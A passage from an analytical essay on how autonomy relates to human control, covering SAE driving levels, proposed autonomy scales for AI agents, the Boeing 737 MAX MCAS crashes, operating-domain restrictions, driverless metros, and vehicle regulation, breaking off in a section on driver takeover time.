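The level doesn't show how many people are helping, either. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main additions to the 2021 edition. A driverless taxi may stop in front of an object and send a remote worker a request to identify it. The worker sees from the cameras that it is an empty bag and signals the taxi to continue. The taxi is still Level 4, because the worker only gave advice. If the design relied on remote staff to take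 over the driving when the system failed, the taxi would be Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because some people use it for any driving automation and others only for Level 5, and because a car that depends on outside communication is arguably not self-sufficient. If autonomy means acting without a person's approval, even a Level 1 cruise control has some, since it adjusts the car's speed many times a minute. Higher levels mostly change who or what monitors the driving and takes over when something goes wrong.

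### The jump from Level 2 to Level 3

A common complaint about the scale is that responsibility shifts too abruptly between Levels 2 and 3. The driver must watch the road continuously at Level 2, however well the system drives, but may look away at Level 3. A carmaker could sell excellent software as Level 2 by telling drivers to keep watching, so two cars that behave identically on an ordinary day could have different levels.

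Level 2 and Level 3 differ in what the system must do as well as in the instructions. A Level 3 system must recognize when it is about to reach its limits and warn the person early enough to take over. A Level 2 system doesn't have to do either, because the driver should already be watching. On most trips nobody would notice this difference, but it matters a great deal when something goes wrong.

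Level 2 also covers a wide range of systems, from a freeway feature that keeps a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the car ahead to software that handles nearly a whole journey under a driver's supervision. Carmakers and journalists have responded with their own labels. Thairath Online's *Update on SAE Levels* (2026) describes a "Level 2++", at which drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, and gives Tesla's FSD v14 as an example. J3016 has no such level, and the system is still Level 2 because the driver must still watch the road.

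SAE International rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would blur the division of duties. It also says that the numbers name categories and do not rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. Audi, for example, introduced hands-free Level 2 driving years after giving up on Level 3, as Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) reports.

The defense is right about fractional levels, because a driver needs to know whether to watch the road, and "watch it half the time" would be a dangerous instruction. It is less convincing about ranking. SAE International itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels", and each step up to Level 4 transfers a duty from the person to the system. The levels can therefore serve as a rough ranking of autonomy, but not of quality.

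A vocabulary can assign duties clearly without making them easy to perform, and the criticism is strongest on this point. A Level 2 driver who has had nothing to do for an hour has the same formal duties as one who has just switched the system on, but the two may differ greatly in their ability to catch an error. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* describes how the standard grew from a list of technical terms to include human roles, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centers. That history suggests that the standard's developers came to see people as part of the system, but defining a role doesn't show how well people perform it.

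Legal responsibility may also shift at a different point. SAE International describes the roles it defines as technical, so a Level 3 label does not by itself determine who pays for a crash.

### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and define five levels by the user's role. The roles, in order, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work, a collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it, and a consultant gives feedback. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for an important step.

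The levels on the agent scale don match the SAE levels with the same numbers. At SAE Level 3, a person must be able to take over. At Level 3 on the agent scale, the user is a consultant and may have no way of doing so. The observer at Level 5, who has only an emergency off-switch, is more like a passenger on the campus shuttle. Feng and colleagues don't require a Level 5 agent to work everywhere, so even an agent that only does sums can qualify. Their scale therefore avoids the problem that SAE International created with its own Level 5.

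They also keep breadth separate by proposing that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. If the developer gave the agent access to a database, or moved it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate would need renewing. SAE International similarly pairs a level with an operating domain.

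Their proposed test is less successful at separating autonomy from capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, *T*, it counts as Level 5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives feedback, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. Suppose two developers each build an agent to run entirely by itself, and one agent is much more skilled. The skilled agent passes alone and gets Level 5. The other passes only with detailed feedback and gets Level 3, although its developer gave it just as much freedom. Feng and colleagues call these early ideas. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is different from how much supervision it will have once people use it.

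Requiring a user's formal approval may also change little in practice. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that first needs a single click from its user. The second has a lower level of autonomy, but if the user always clicks, the risks are about the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the driving automation levels, and the resulting scale combines autonomy with task scope. At their Level 1, a system "can conduct a single automated task" while a person directly oversees everything else. At Level 2, it can do a range of tasks, but the person must stay engaged and be ready to take control. At Level 3, it does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At Level 4, it does all tasks in certain circumstances, and at Level 5, it does all tasks without oversight.

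Counting tasks makes some sense for a car because steering and managing speed are parts of one job, so a system that takes on both does more of the driving. But an AI agent's tasks can be unrelated. Suppose a program sorts a user's email, and its developer then extends it to book flights and pay invoices. The user watches it as closely as before and can stop it just as easily. Its autonomy could still rise from Level 1 to Level 2 on this scale, simply because it does more things.

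Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score generality separately from autonomy, so they could count breadth twice. When they score real systems, however, they seem to base autonomy mainly on supervision. They give AlphaGo 1 for generality. Its single task would also suggest Level 1 for autonomy, but they give it 3 because it chooses its moves without oversight. They also score *efficacy*, which is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy and a Waymo taxi gets 4, since a bad move in Go can't injure anyone.

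The flaw in the definitions would still matter to researchers using the scale to study whether scope or autonomy makes AI harder to control. At the lowest levels, systems with more tasks would tend to score higher for autonomy by definition, so researchers could blame autonomy for problems caused by scope. The overlap would disappear if those levels were defined by how closely a person supervises the system, and the number of tasks were measured only on the generality scale.

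## Why would acting without waiting for a person weaken control?

A navigation app directs a driver to turn left into a street that is closed. The driver sees the barrier, drives straight on and loses a few seconds. If a system that steers the car makes the same mistake, the car turns and is already heading for the barrier when the driver works out what has happened.

Steering also changes what the system senses next. Suppose a lane-keeping system mistakes the line that leads to an exit for the edge of its own lane. It follows the line, and a moment later the exit fills the camera's view while the correct lane is off to one side, so the new view seems to confirm the mistake. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the same cycle for AI models that interact with the world. At step *n* the model takes an action *a*ₙ, the world responds, and the model chooses *a*ₙ₊₁ based partly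 on that response. A driver can ignore bad route advice before it affects where the car goes, but automated steering moves the car without a person in between.

The same loop can also correct errors. A car that drifts a few centimeters off center senses the drift and steers back, many times a minute, without a person's help. Amo Alonso and Pavone, drawing on methods from the engineering of aircraft and power grids, see this kind of feedback as the main way to control an AI model. They argue that engineers never fully understood jet engines or chemical reactors, but could control them by measuring a few important quantities as they ran and correcting them. A closed loop becomes a problem when its measurements are wrong and a person has to step in.

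### How much time a person has

A person correcting a machine reacts more slowly than the machine does. The correction works only if the person can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs.

The time left depends on how fast the machine's error grows. Take a car in the middle of its lane on a straight road, with 0.9 meters to spare on each side. Its software wrongly steers into a curve of radius *R*. At speed *v* the car accelerates sideways at *v*²/*R*, so it reaches the edge of the lane after a time *T* given by

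½(*v*²/*R*)*T*² = 0.9, or *T* = √(1.8*R*)/*v*.

At 70 miles an hour, with a turning radius of 600 meters, *T* is about 1.05 seconds. Halving the speed doubles it to 2.1 seconds. Limiting the software's *authority*, meaning how large an action it can take, also gives the driver more time. If the software can't steer more sharply than a curve with a radius of 2,400 meters, the driver has 2.1 seconds at 70 miles an hour.

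A brief steering error leaves the driver more time to respond than a long one, but the car can still leave its lane after the error ends. Suppose the software steers wrongly for half a second and then straightens the wheel. The car is still pointing slightly out of its lane, and it crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds unless the driver steers back.

Some effects are irreversible. A driver can steer back from a lane marking but can't undo a collision. To avoid one, the driver has to intervene before the impact, while steering or braking can still help.

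Drivers have less time to act when they can't easily tell what state the system is in. A driver who can't tell whether the software has detected a stopped truck must first work out whether to intervene. Deciding also takes longer if several warnings sound at once.

Chin and colleagues describe such problems using Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, a principle from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. The law holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs the thing it regulates. The responses must also be quick enough. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do in operation, and only the second counts toward control. A car's brakes may be able to prevent nearly any crash, but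 control depends on how much of that braking a surprised driver will use in the second available.

### A narrow function that two crews could not correct

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software followed fixed rules, used no machine learning, and had a tiny task scope. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted farther forward, and in a few unusual maneuvers they made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allowed. MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

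MCAS activated based on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor on the captain's side read about 20 degrees higher than the other. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff, killing 346 people in all, as the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts.

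FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, describes how MCAS behaved. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But MCAS reset when they released the switches, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Each push added a fixed amount to the stabilizer's current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation and not to the total. After several activations, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

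*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by America's accident investigators, the NTSB, describes flight recorder data that show this happening on the Lion Air flight. In roughly the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it every time, though not fully in the last few. Each correction allowed MCAS to activate again five seconds later.

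Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond immediately. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the guidance Boeing followed allowed three seconds for this response. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabilizer moves about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and completes its whole movement in ten. A Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA. The test used an earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing extended to lower speeds in 2016, but it directly measured the pilot response time on which the safety case depended.

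Boeing's later simulator tests were also too easy. They measured how long pilots took to notice a moving stabilizer, which Boeing's engineers moved as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the bad sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made the captain's column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The crews first had to work out which of these alarms mattered. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly allowed for the effect of all these alerts on the pilots' response.

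A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA inferred that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could handle it. That inference looks too generous, because this crew had help and may have had some warning. Indonesia's accident investigators, in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describe an additional pilot in the observer's seat who warned that the aircraft was diving, and suggest that the captain may have known about earlier instrument trouble and the recent replacement of the sensor. After landing, the captain reported some of the warnings but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew took off without knowing how he had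 dealt with the fault.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure that used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used them, but they had not first brought the stabilizer all the way back, so the aircraft remained nose-heavy and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the switches were apparently no longer in the cutout position. The crew made two brief nose-up adjustments, MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched down. Switching off the function had stopped the error from growing but had not removed the error that had already built up, much like the car that still points out of its lane after the steering has straightened.

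MCAS shows that a narrow task is not enough to keep a machine under control. Drexler relies on developers to find most failures by testing, but MCAS had an extremely narrow task and the tests still missed the combination that mattered. Investigators disagree on whether the design broke the rules. The Indonesian findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, state that reliance on one sensor met all certification requirements, while the House committee considers it contrary to an FAA requirement.

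Someone on Drexler's side could reasonably reply that the narrow task made MCAS unusually easy to repair, but the FAA still spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft. The repair is also evidence against putting all the blame on autonomy, because the new MCAS still acts without asking the pilots. It compares both sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column. A separate monitor shuts down wrong stabilizer commands from the flight computers. The FAA said it wanted safe flight to no longer depend on how promptly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

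Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stresses that Boeing had to change little of MCAS to make a false activation harmless. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and expanded pilot training, so we can't tell from the recertified aircraft's record how much each change contributed. MCAS still does the same task and acts without waiting for a pilot, but its errors are now far easier to manage.

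### Systems that act without asking and prevent crashes

Millions of cars have two functions that act without the driver's approval. Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. Electronic stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back to the direction the driver is steering.

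Both functions reduce crashes, so acting faster than a person can respond need not be dangerous. Fewer crashes don't mean that drivers can correct a false activation, though, and often they probably can't, because the braking is over before they have decided what to do.

One reason is that a system may act while the person still has time to decide. MCAS intervened in aircraft that the pilots could have flown without it. Emergency braking takes less control from the driver because it usually begins when the driver has almost no time left to decide.

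Cars and aircraft also differ in what happens after a mistake. A car that brakes for a shadow may be hit from behind, but otherwise it slows or stops, and the driver can drive on. An aircraft can't stop in the air while its crew reads a checklist. The car is also likely to pass the shadow within a second or two, whereas the sensor on the Lion Air flight gave wrong readings from takeoff until the crash.

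Stability control also has the advantage of taking its goal from the driver, so the target changes when she turns the wheel. By contrast, when the Lion Air pilots trimmed the nose up, the end of their input triggered MCAS again.

Automatic emergency brakes and MCAS differ more in how far an error can go and what effects remain afterwards than in whether they have a second sensor or an off switch. Some emergency brakes work with a single camera or radar, and MCAS had an off switch.

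| System | Can a false activation build up? | What limits the action? | What does the person face afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MCAS as first built** | Yes, with another push five seconds after each correction | 2.5 degrees per activation, with no cap low enough to protect the pilots' control | A nose-heavy aircraft that someone must hold up |
| **MCAS after the redesign** | No, only one activation per episode | A cap that leaves the pilots enough control through the column | An aircraft they can fly with the column alone |
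| **Emergency braking** | Rarely, because the car slows or passes the supposed obstacle | It can only slow the car | A slower or stationary car, perhaps with traffic close behind |
| **Stability control** | Possibly, if a sensor stays wrong | Mainly braking at individual wheels | A slower car, perhaps pulling slightly to one side |

### Is "autonomy" too coarse a word?

The two versions of MCAS have the same task scope and, by any ordinary definition, the same autonomy, but a crew can recover far more easily from a mistake by one than by the other. A scale based only on whether a person approves each action would give them the same score.

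When a system acts without waiting for a person, more of its mistakes become actions before anyone has checked them. Route advice can't steer a car into a barrier, and a warning light in place of MCAS could not have moved the stabilizer. Karnofsky and other critics of autonomous AI conclude from this that people lose control, but that follows only if the mistakes do serious harm before anyone can correct them, which depends on the particular control loop. In these cases, the most important features seem to be whether errors accumulate and whether the person can still recover once the system has stopped. Speed and authority matter largely because they determine how soon recovery becomes impossible. Four designs are too few to rank these features firmly, and the cars and aircraft differ in many other ways.

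Whether people kept control of the 737 MAX also depends on whether "people" means the crew or the regulator. The Ethiopian crew lost control in about six minutes. Three days later the FAA grounded every 737 MAX under its authority, which was quick for a regulator but too late to help anyone on board. The FAA had already had more than four months since the first crash to act. A fleet operator can likewise take driverless cars off the road, but not fast enough to stop a crash already under way.

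Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. MCAS is a good example, as its only purpose was to make the control column feel right. Their framework is less useful for predicting failures. The Lion Air crash could count as a failure of sensing, of decision-making or of requisite variety, and they accept that one event often allows several descriptions. The time condition is cruder but easier to test before anyone is hurt, because engineers can measure how fast an error grows and how long unprepared people take to respond.

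When a person is too slow to correct a machine, a second machine may be fast enough. Amo Alonso and Pavone want AI models to run under automatic controllers that sense what the model is doing and correct it in real time, without retraining. They point out that training can't cover every situation in which people will use a model, and that changing a model's internal parameters is the slowest form of correction. The new monitor on the 737 MAX works in much the same way on a far simpler system. It gives the pilots more control by acting without them, which suggests that autonomy and control are not simply opposites. But MCAS was itself an automatic controller that Boeing had added to make the aircraft behave better. A second controller offers little protection if it depends on the same sensor as the first, because one false reading can make both fail.

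## Does restricting where a car may drive limit what can go wrong?

Boeing made false activations of MCAS manageable by limiting what the software could do. A car company can also limit where and when its software drives. Drexler would expect this to improve control. People who blame autonomy would expect fewer errors, but no better chance of correcting them at any given speed.

### Writing and checking the boundary

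A car is within its operating domain only when all of the domain's conditions hold at once. A taxi company might allow its cars on the streets of one district, at up to 30 miles an hour, in daylight and in no more than light rain. If a storm begins, a taxi is outside its domain even if it is on a permitted street and driving below 30 miles an hour.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already gives one such domain legal force, for automated lane-keeping systems. These are Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's input. A driver can turn one on only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be belted in and available to take over, the weather must be suitable, and the system must have checked itself for faults. If any of these conditions is no longer met,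 the system generally has to signal the driver to take over.

California lets the manufacturer define more of the domain. Under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must either list conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, in which its cars can't drive themselves reliably, or explain how the cars will safely stop driving themselves in those conditions. It must also certify that it has designed the cars so that they can't drive themselves in areas outside the domain.

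A car can check its location against a map, but weather is harder to judge. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) discusses an automated truck that carries goods between depots and runs into heavy snow. The truck's sensors have to measure the snowfall correctly, its software has to recognize that the snowfall exceeds the limit of the truck's permitted domain, and this has to trigger a maneuver that brings the truck to safety. If, hypothetically, each of these three steps worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the truck would fail to respond to about 3% of heavy snowfalls. The paper suggests that operators track how often their trucks miss snowfall after deployment, because a high rate would undermine the whole argument for safety.

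A car can also be inside its domain and still face something its software never learned to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the domain, *C*, from the software's learned approximation of it, *M*. A horse-drawn carriage on a permitted street on a sunny day may be in *C* but not in *M*, and every check of the road, the speed and the weather would still pass.

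This gap is hard to close. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly use machine learning where they can't fully specify the conditions in advance, so that the software can learn from examples instead. They could train a second program to recognize unfamiliar scenes, but according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), that program would need its own operating domain and evidence of safety.

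### What happens at the edge

Regulation 157 sets different warning times for events the system can foresee and those it can't. If the car is approaching a highway exit on its route, the system must warn the driver early enough that the car could stop before the exit even if the driver did nothing. If the car meets unexpected roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must warn the driver as soon as it detects them. It makes the warning more insistent after four seconds at most. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system normally waits until at least ten seconds after the first warning, then begins a *minimum risk maneuver*, which brings the car to a standstill.

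These times determine how much road the car needs. At 130 km/h (about 81 miles an hour) a car covers 36.1 meters a second. If it holds that speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the normal maximum for this maneuver, it travels

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 meters.

At 60 km/h the total is about 201 meters. The system may slow down during the ten seconds, which shortens both distances. But if it meets an unexpected fog bank, it must keep driving for those ten seconds in conditions that may already be outside its domain. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

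A Level 4 car has no driver to warn. California lets manufacturers choose among several responses, such as pulling out of the traffic lanes or continuing to a place where the car can safely stop. Engineers can also make the car respond before it reaches the boundary, for example by slowing down as fog thickens. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews such work, including a finding by Lee and colleagues (2024) that when and how a car makes an emergency stop affects how safely the stop ends.

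### Fewer situations, better maps and less energy

If a car never drives at night, its engineers don't have to prepare it for unlit cyclists. Keeping maps accurate is also far less work for one district than for a whole state, and California requires a manufacturer to keep updating its maps as the streets in the car's operating area change.

Lower speed also makes crashes less severe, because a car's kinetic energy is

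*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 2,000-kilogram car has about 278 kilojoules at 60 km/h and 69 kilojoules at 30 km/h. Halving the speed has cut the energy to a quarter. The distance the car needs to brake falls to a quarter too, from about 28 meters to 7 if it slows at 5 meters per second squared.

A speed limit improves control more than the other usual restrictions do, because it gives people more time to step in. It also helps with hazards that nobody foresaw, because a slower car has less energy in any collision. Engineers have to know where or when a hazard occurs before they can exclude it by restricting location or weather.

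### The variety left on an ordinary road

Regulation 157 covers roads where pedestrians are prohibited and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It still requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, and to try to reduce the danger at higher speeds. It also requires a strategy for vehicles coming the wrong way down the car's lane. Its drafters evidently expected that the law and the road design would not always keep people out of the car's path.

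The main objection to relying on an operating domain is that, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it is impossible to list every driving situation within its boundaries. Suppose a simplified scene has 20 features, such as the light, the weather and the position of the nearest cyclist, and each feature has five possible values. There are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. If the domain fixes five of the features at a single value each, it removes more than 99.9% of the combinations, but about 31 billion remain, which is too many for engineers to test one by one.

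Most of those scenes are harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if the developers never saw it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say the difficulty arises because dangerous events are rare and scattered among an enormous number of possible scenes. Developers therefore have few examples of the events that matter most.

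An example with invented numbers shows how this limits what a restriction can achieve. Suppose an unrestricted car has 80 serious crashes per 100 million miles because of common hazards, such as darkness and heavy rain. Over the same distance, it also meets each of 1,000 kinds of rare event once on average, and 2% of these encounters end in a serious crash, which adds 20 crashes. Restricting the car to daylight and dry weather removes 75 of the 80 crashes caused by common hazards, along with 250 kinds of rare event that happen only at night or in the wet.

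| Invented example: serious crashes per 100 million miles | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Common hazards | 80 | 5 |
| Rare events | 20 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **20** |
| **Share from rare events** | **20%** | **75%** |

The restriction prevents four in five crashes. But rare events cause three-quarters of those that remain, and excluding the other common hazards would prevent only five more crashes. These proportions depend on the numbers chosen. If rare events had caused 2 crashes at the start instead of 20, they would cause only about 23% of the crashes after the restriction.

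Testing would find few of the rare events in the example. California requires at least 100,000 miles of testing before a company can deploy an ordinary driverless car commercially, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the rules. Over that distance, the restricted car would encounter, on average, fewer than one of its 750 remaining kinds of rare event. A fleet that drove 100 million miles would encounter about 63% of them. Drexler's idea that cars can learn as a fleet helps here, but the fleet would do most of this learning with passengers on board and other people on the road.

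Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that real driving may well have a "heavy-tailed" distribution of hazards, with a great many hazards that are each very rare. If so, substantial risk could remain after a company releases its cars. They criticize ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, because it presumes that the car's risk is acceptable at release, even though it allows for later improvements. They favor UL 4600, another safety standard, because it requires companies to keep collecting evidence from the road and using it to reduce risk.

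Drexler infers that a system with a single job faces only a small number of possible surprises. Rare events weaken that inference, because a car can encounter a wide range of things on a public street even though its job is narrow. This is also why Drexler wanted to give cars some knowledge of human behavior from outside traffic. Human drivers meet strange events too, and often handle them by drawing on what they know from the rest of life.

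### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros are highly autonomous, but few unexpected things can enter their surroundings. The first opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Railway Technology, a trade publication. In its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) reported that 42 cities had 64 fully automated lines by December 2018, with 1,026 kilometers of track. UITP (2021) later reported that a quarter of the world's metros had at least one such line.

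Fully automated metros seem to have a good safety record, although the evidence is weaker than their long history might suggest. Railway Technology calls the record "enviable". UITP, which represents the industry, told BusinessDay that these metros are generally safer because people make fewer of the safety-critical decisions. Neither judgment is a substitute for independent accident rates. OECD's *Washington Metro Approves Full Automation of Red Line Trains Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that when Washington's transit authority approved a $913 million plan to remove the operators from its Red Line trains, critics worried about safety because of past fatal incidents linked to automated systems.

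If driverless metros' good record is real, their narrow task can't fully explain it. A driverless taxi also has a single job, but it shares the street with cyclists, delivery vans and children. A metro company can keep almost all people and vehicles off its tracks with tunnels, fences and platform doors. Signals keep the trains apart, so a train that senses a problem can usually stop without being hit by another, whereas a taxi that stops in a busy lane has no such protection.

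In Europe, rail is already the safest way to travel by land, even though people drive most of the trains. This suggests that the closed track and the signals account for much of the safety, whoever is driving. But driving a train is also simpler than driving a car. A train can't steer, so the software driving it has to decide little more than when to start, how fast to go and when to stop. We therefore can't tell from metros exactly how much of their safety comes from the closed track and how much from the simpler task.

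Driverless trains have run for decades without frequent disasters, which counts against the view that high autonomy is always dangerous. Operators achieved this largely by controlling what the trains could encounter. This protection fails when passengers get out and walk along the track, even if the train's software is working perfectly. UITP has published lessons from such "spontaneous evacuations", in which people leave a train without help from staff.

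### Moving the boundary by law

Cities can't fence off every street, but regulators can decide how large a domain to permit. The original version of Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, a speed suited to traffic jams. Four months before it took effect, Germany had proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h. Most of the countries that commented were fairly supportive, but Switzerland objected, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to document GRVA/2020/33* (2020). The higher limit came into force in January 2023, according to the list of versions in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

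After the change, a car at full speed had about 4.7 times as much kinetic energy as before. In return, the United Nations required better equipment. A system with a top speed of 60 km/h must be able to detect what is ahead at 46 meters, and one with a top speed of 130 km/h must do so at 150 meters. Both distances assume that the car brakes at 5 meters per second squared. At that rate, the slower car needs 28 meters to stop, which leaves it 18 meters, or about 1.1 seconds, to react. The faster car needs 130 meters and has about half a second to react. That may be enough time for a computer, but a driver who has been reading a book could not realistically help.

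A car that drives faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes by itself during a minimum risk maneuver, so that it can try to reach the shoulder. When regulators widened the domain to higher speeds, they therefore required the car to do more on its own if the driver failed to respond, even though its autonomy level was still 3. This makes breadth and autonomy hard to separate here.

In 2025 regulators also limited routine lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). All 37 parties present voted for the change.

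The United Nations is moving toward rules that don't depend on one type of road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the global rules its vehicle standards forum approved in June 2026 require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Siddartha Khastgir, an automated-driving researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "use-case agnostic". It places more weight on evidence of how well a car drives and less on fixed limits on road type and speed. One part of the package, the draft UN Regulation 185, is still pending. Countries have six months to object under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, and the draft fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

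Under California's rules, a manufacturer can no longer expand its domain quickly by changing its own policy. It needs the DMV's approval before it adds a new area or type of road, changes its operating hours, removes a weather restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For an ordinary car, it must submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 miles of testing in the new domain.

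The DMV can also shrink a domain after cars are on the road. It can limit "fleet size, location, speed and weather" (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also allow it to limit hours and require a person on board. If the DMV sees an imminent hazard, it can impose restrictions immediately. The manufacturer can have them lifted by submitting data that show it has dealt with the problem.

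These restrictions work in different ways. Halving the fleet roughly halves the number of rare events the cars meet, but doesn't make any single car safer. A lower speed limit gives every car more time to stop. Putting a person on board doesn't change the domain, but adds someone who may be able to intervene.

Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have also been able to exclude driverless cars from an area, such as the streets around a fire. Each company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. A car traveling at 25 miles an hour can cover about 0.8 miles in that time, so this power can keep a fleet away from a long emergency but can't stop a car that is about to drive over a fire hose. To stop that car, officials must be able to reach the company's remote staff within 30 seconds, and the staff must be able to immobilize it.

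These powers may not last. Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has promised legal action and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. The rules also apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so the DMV can restrict a driverless taxi to a few streets in dry weather but has no such power under them over a Level 2 car, whose driver may use the software on roads the maker never intended it for.

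## Can a person take over in time?

Restricting the operating domain still leaves some errors, and at Levels 2 and 3 a person has to deal with them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why that person may be badly placed to do so. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle rare, difficult situations without the routine work that used to provide practice.

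An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for months may overshoot like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Operators need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds to work out what is happening on the road.

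Watching a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also watch less closely when a machine usually works, which is known as *automation complacency*. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

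Her argument applies only partly to cars. Most people with a Level 2 car still drive it themselves for part of each trip, so their skills probably fade less than a plant operator's. But drivers get no special training, and a car can leave its lane in about a second.

### From the warning to the first action

Researchers usually measure *takeover time*, which runs from a warning or critical event to the driver's first intervention. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of it. They break the process into stages, which a driver reading a message on her phone would go through in this order:

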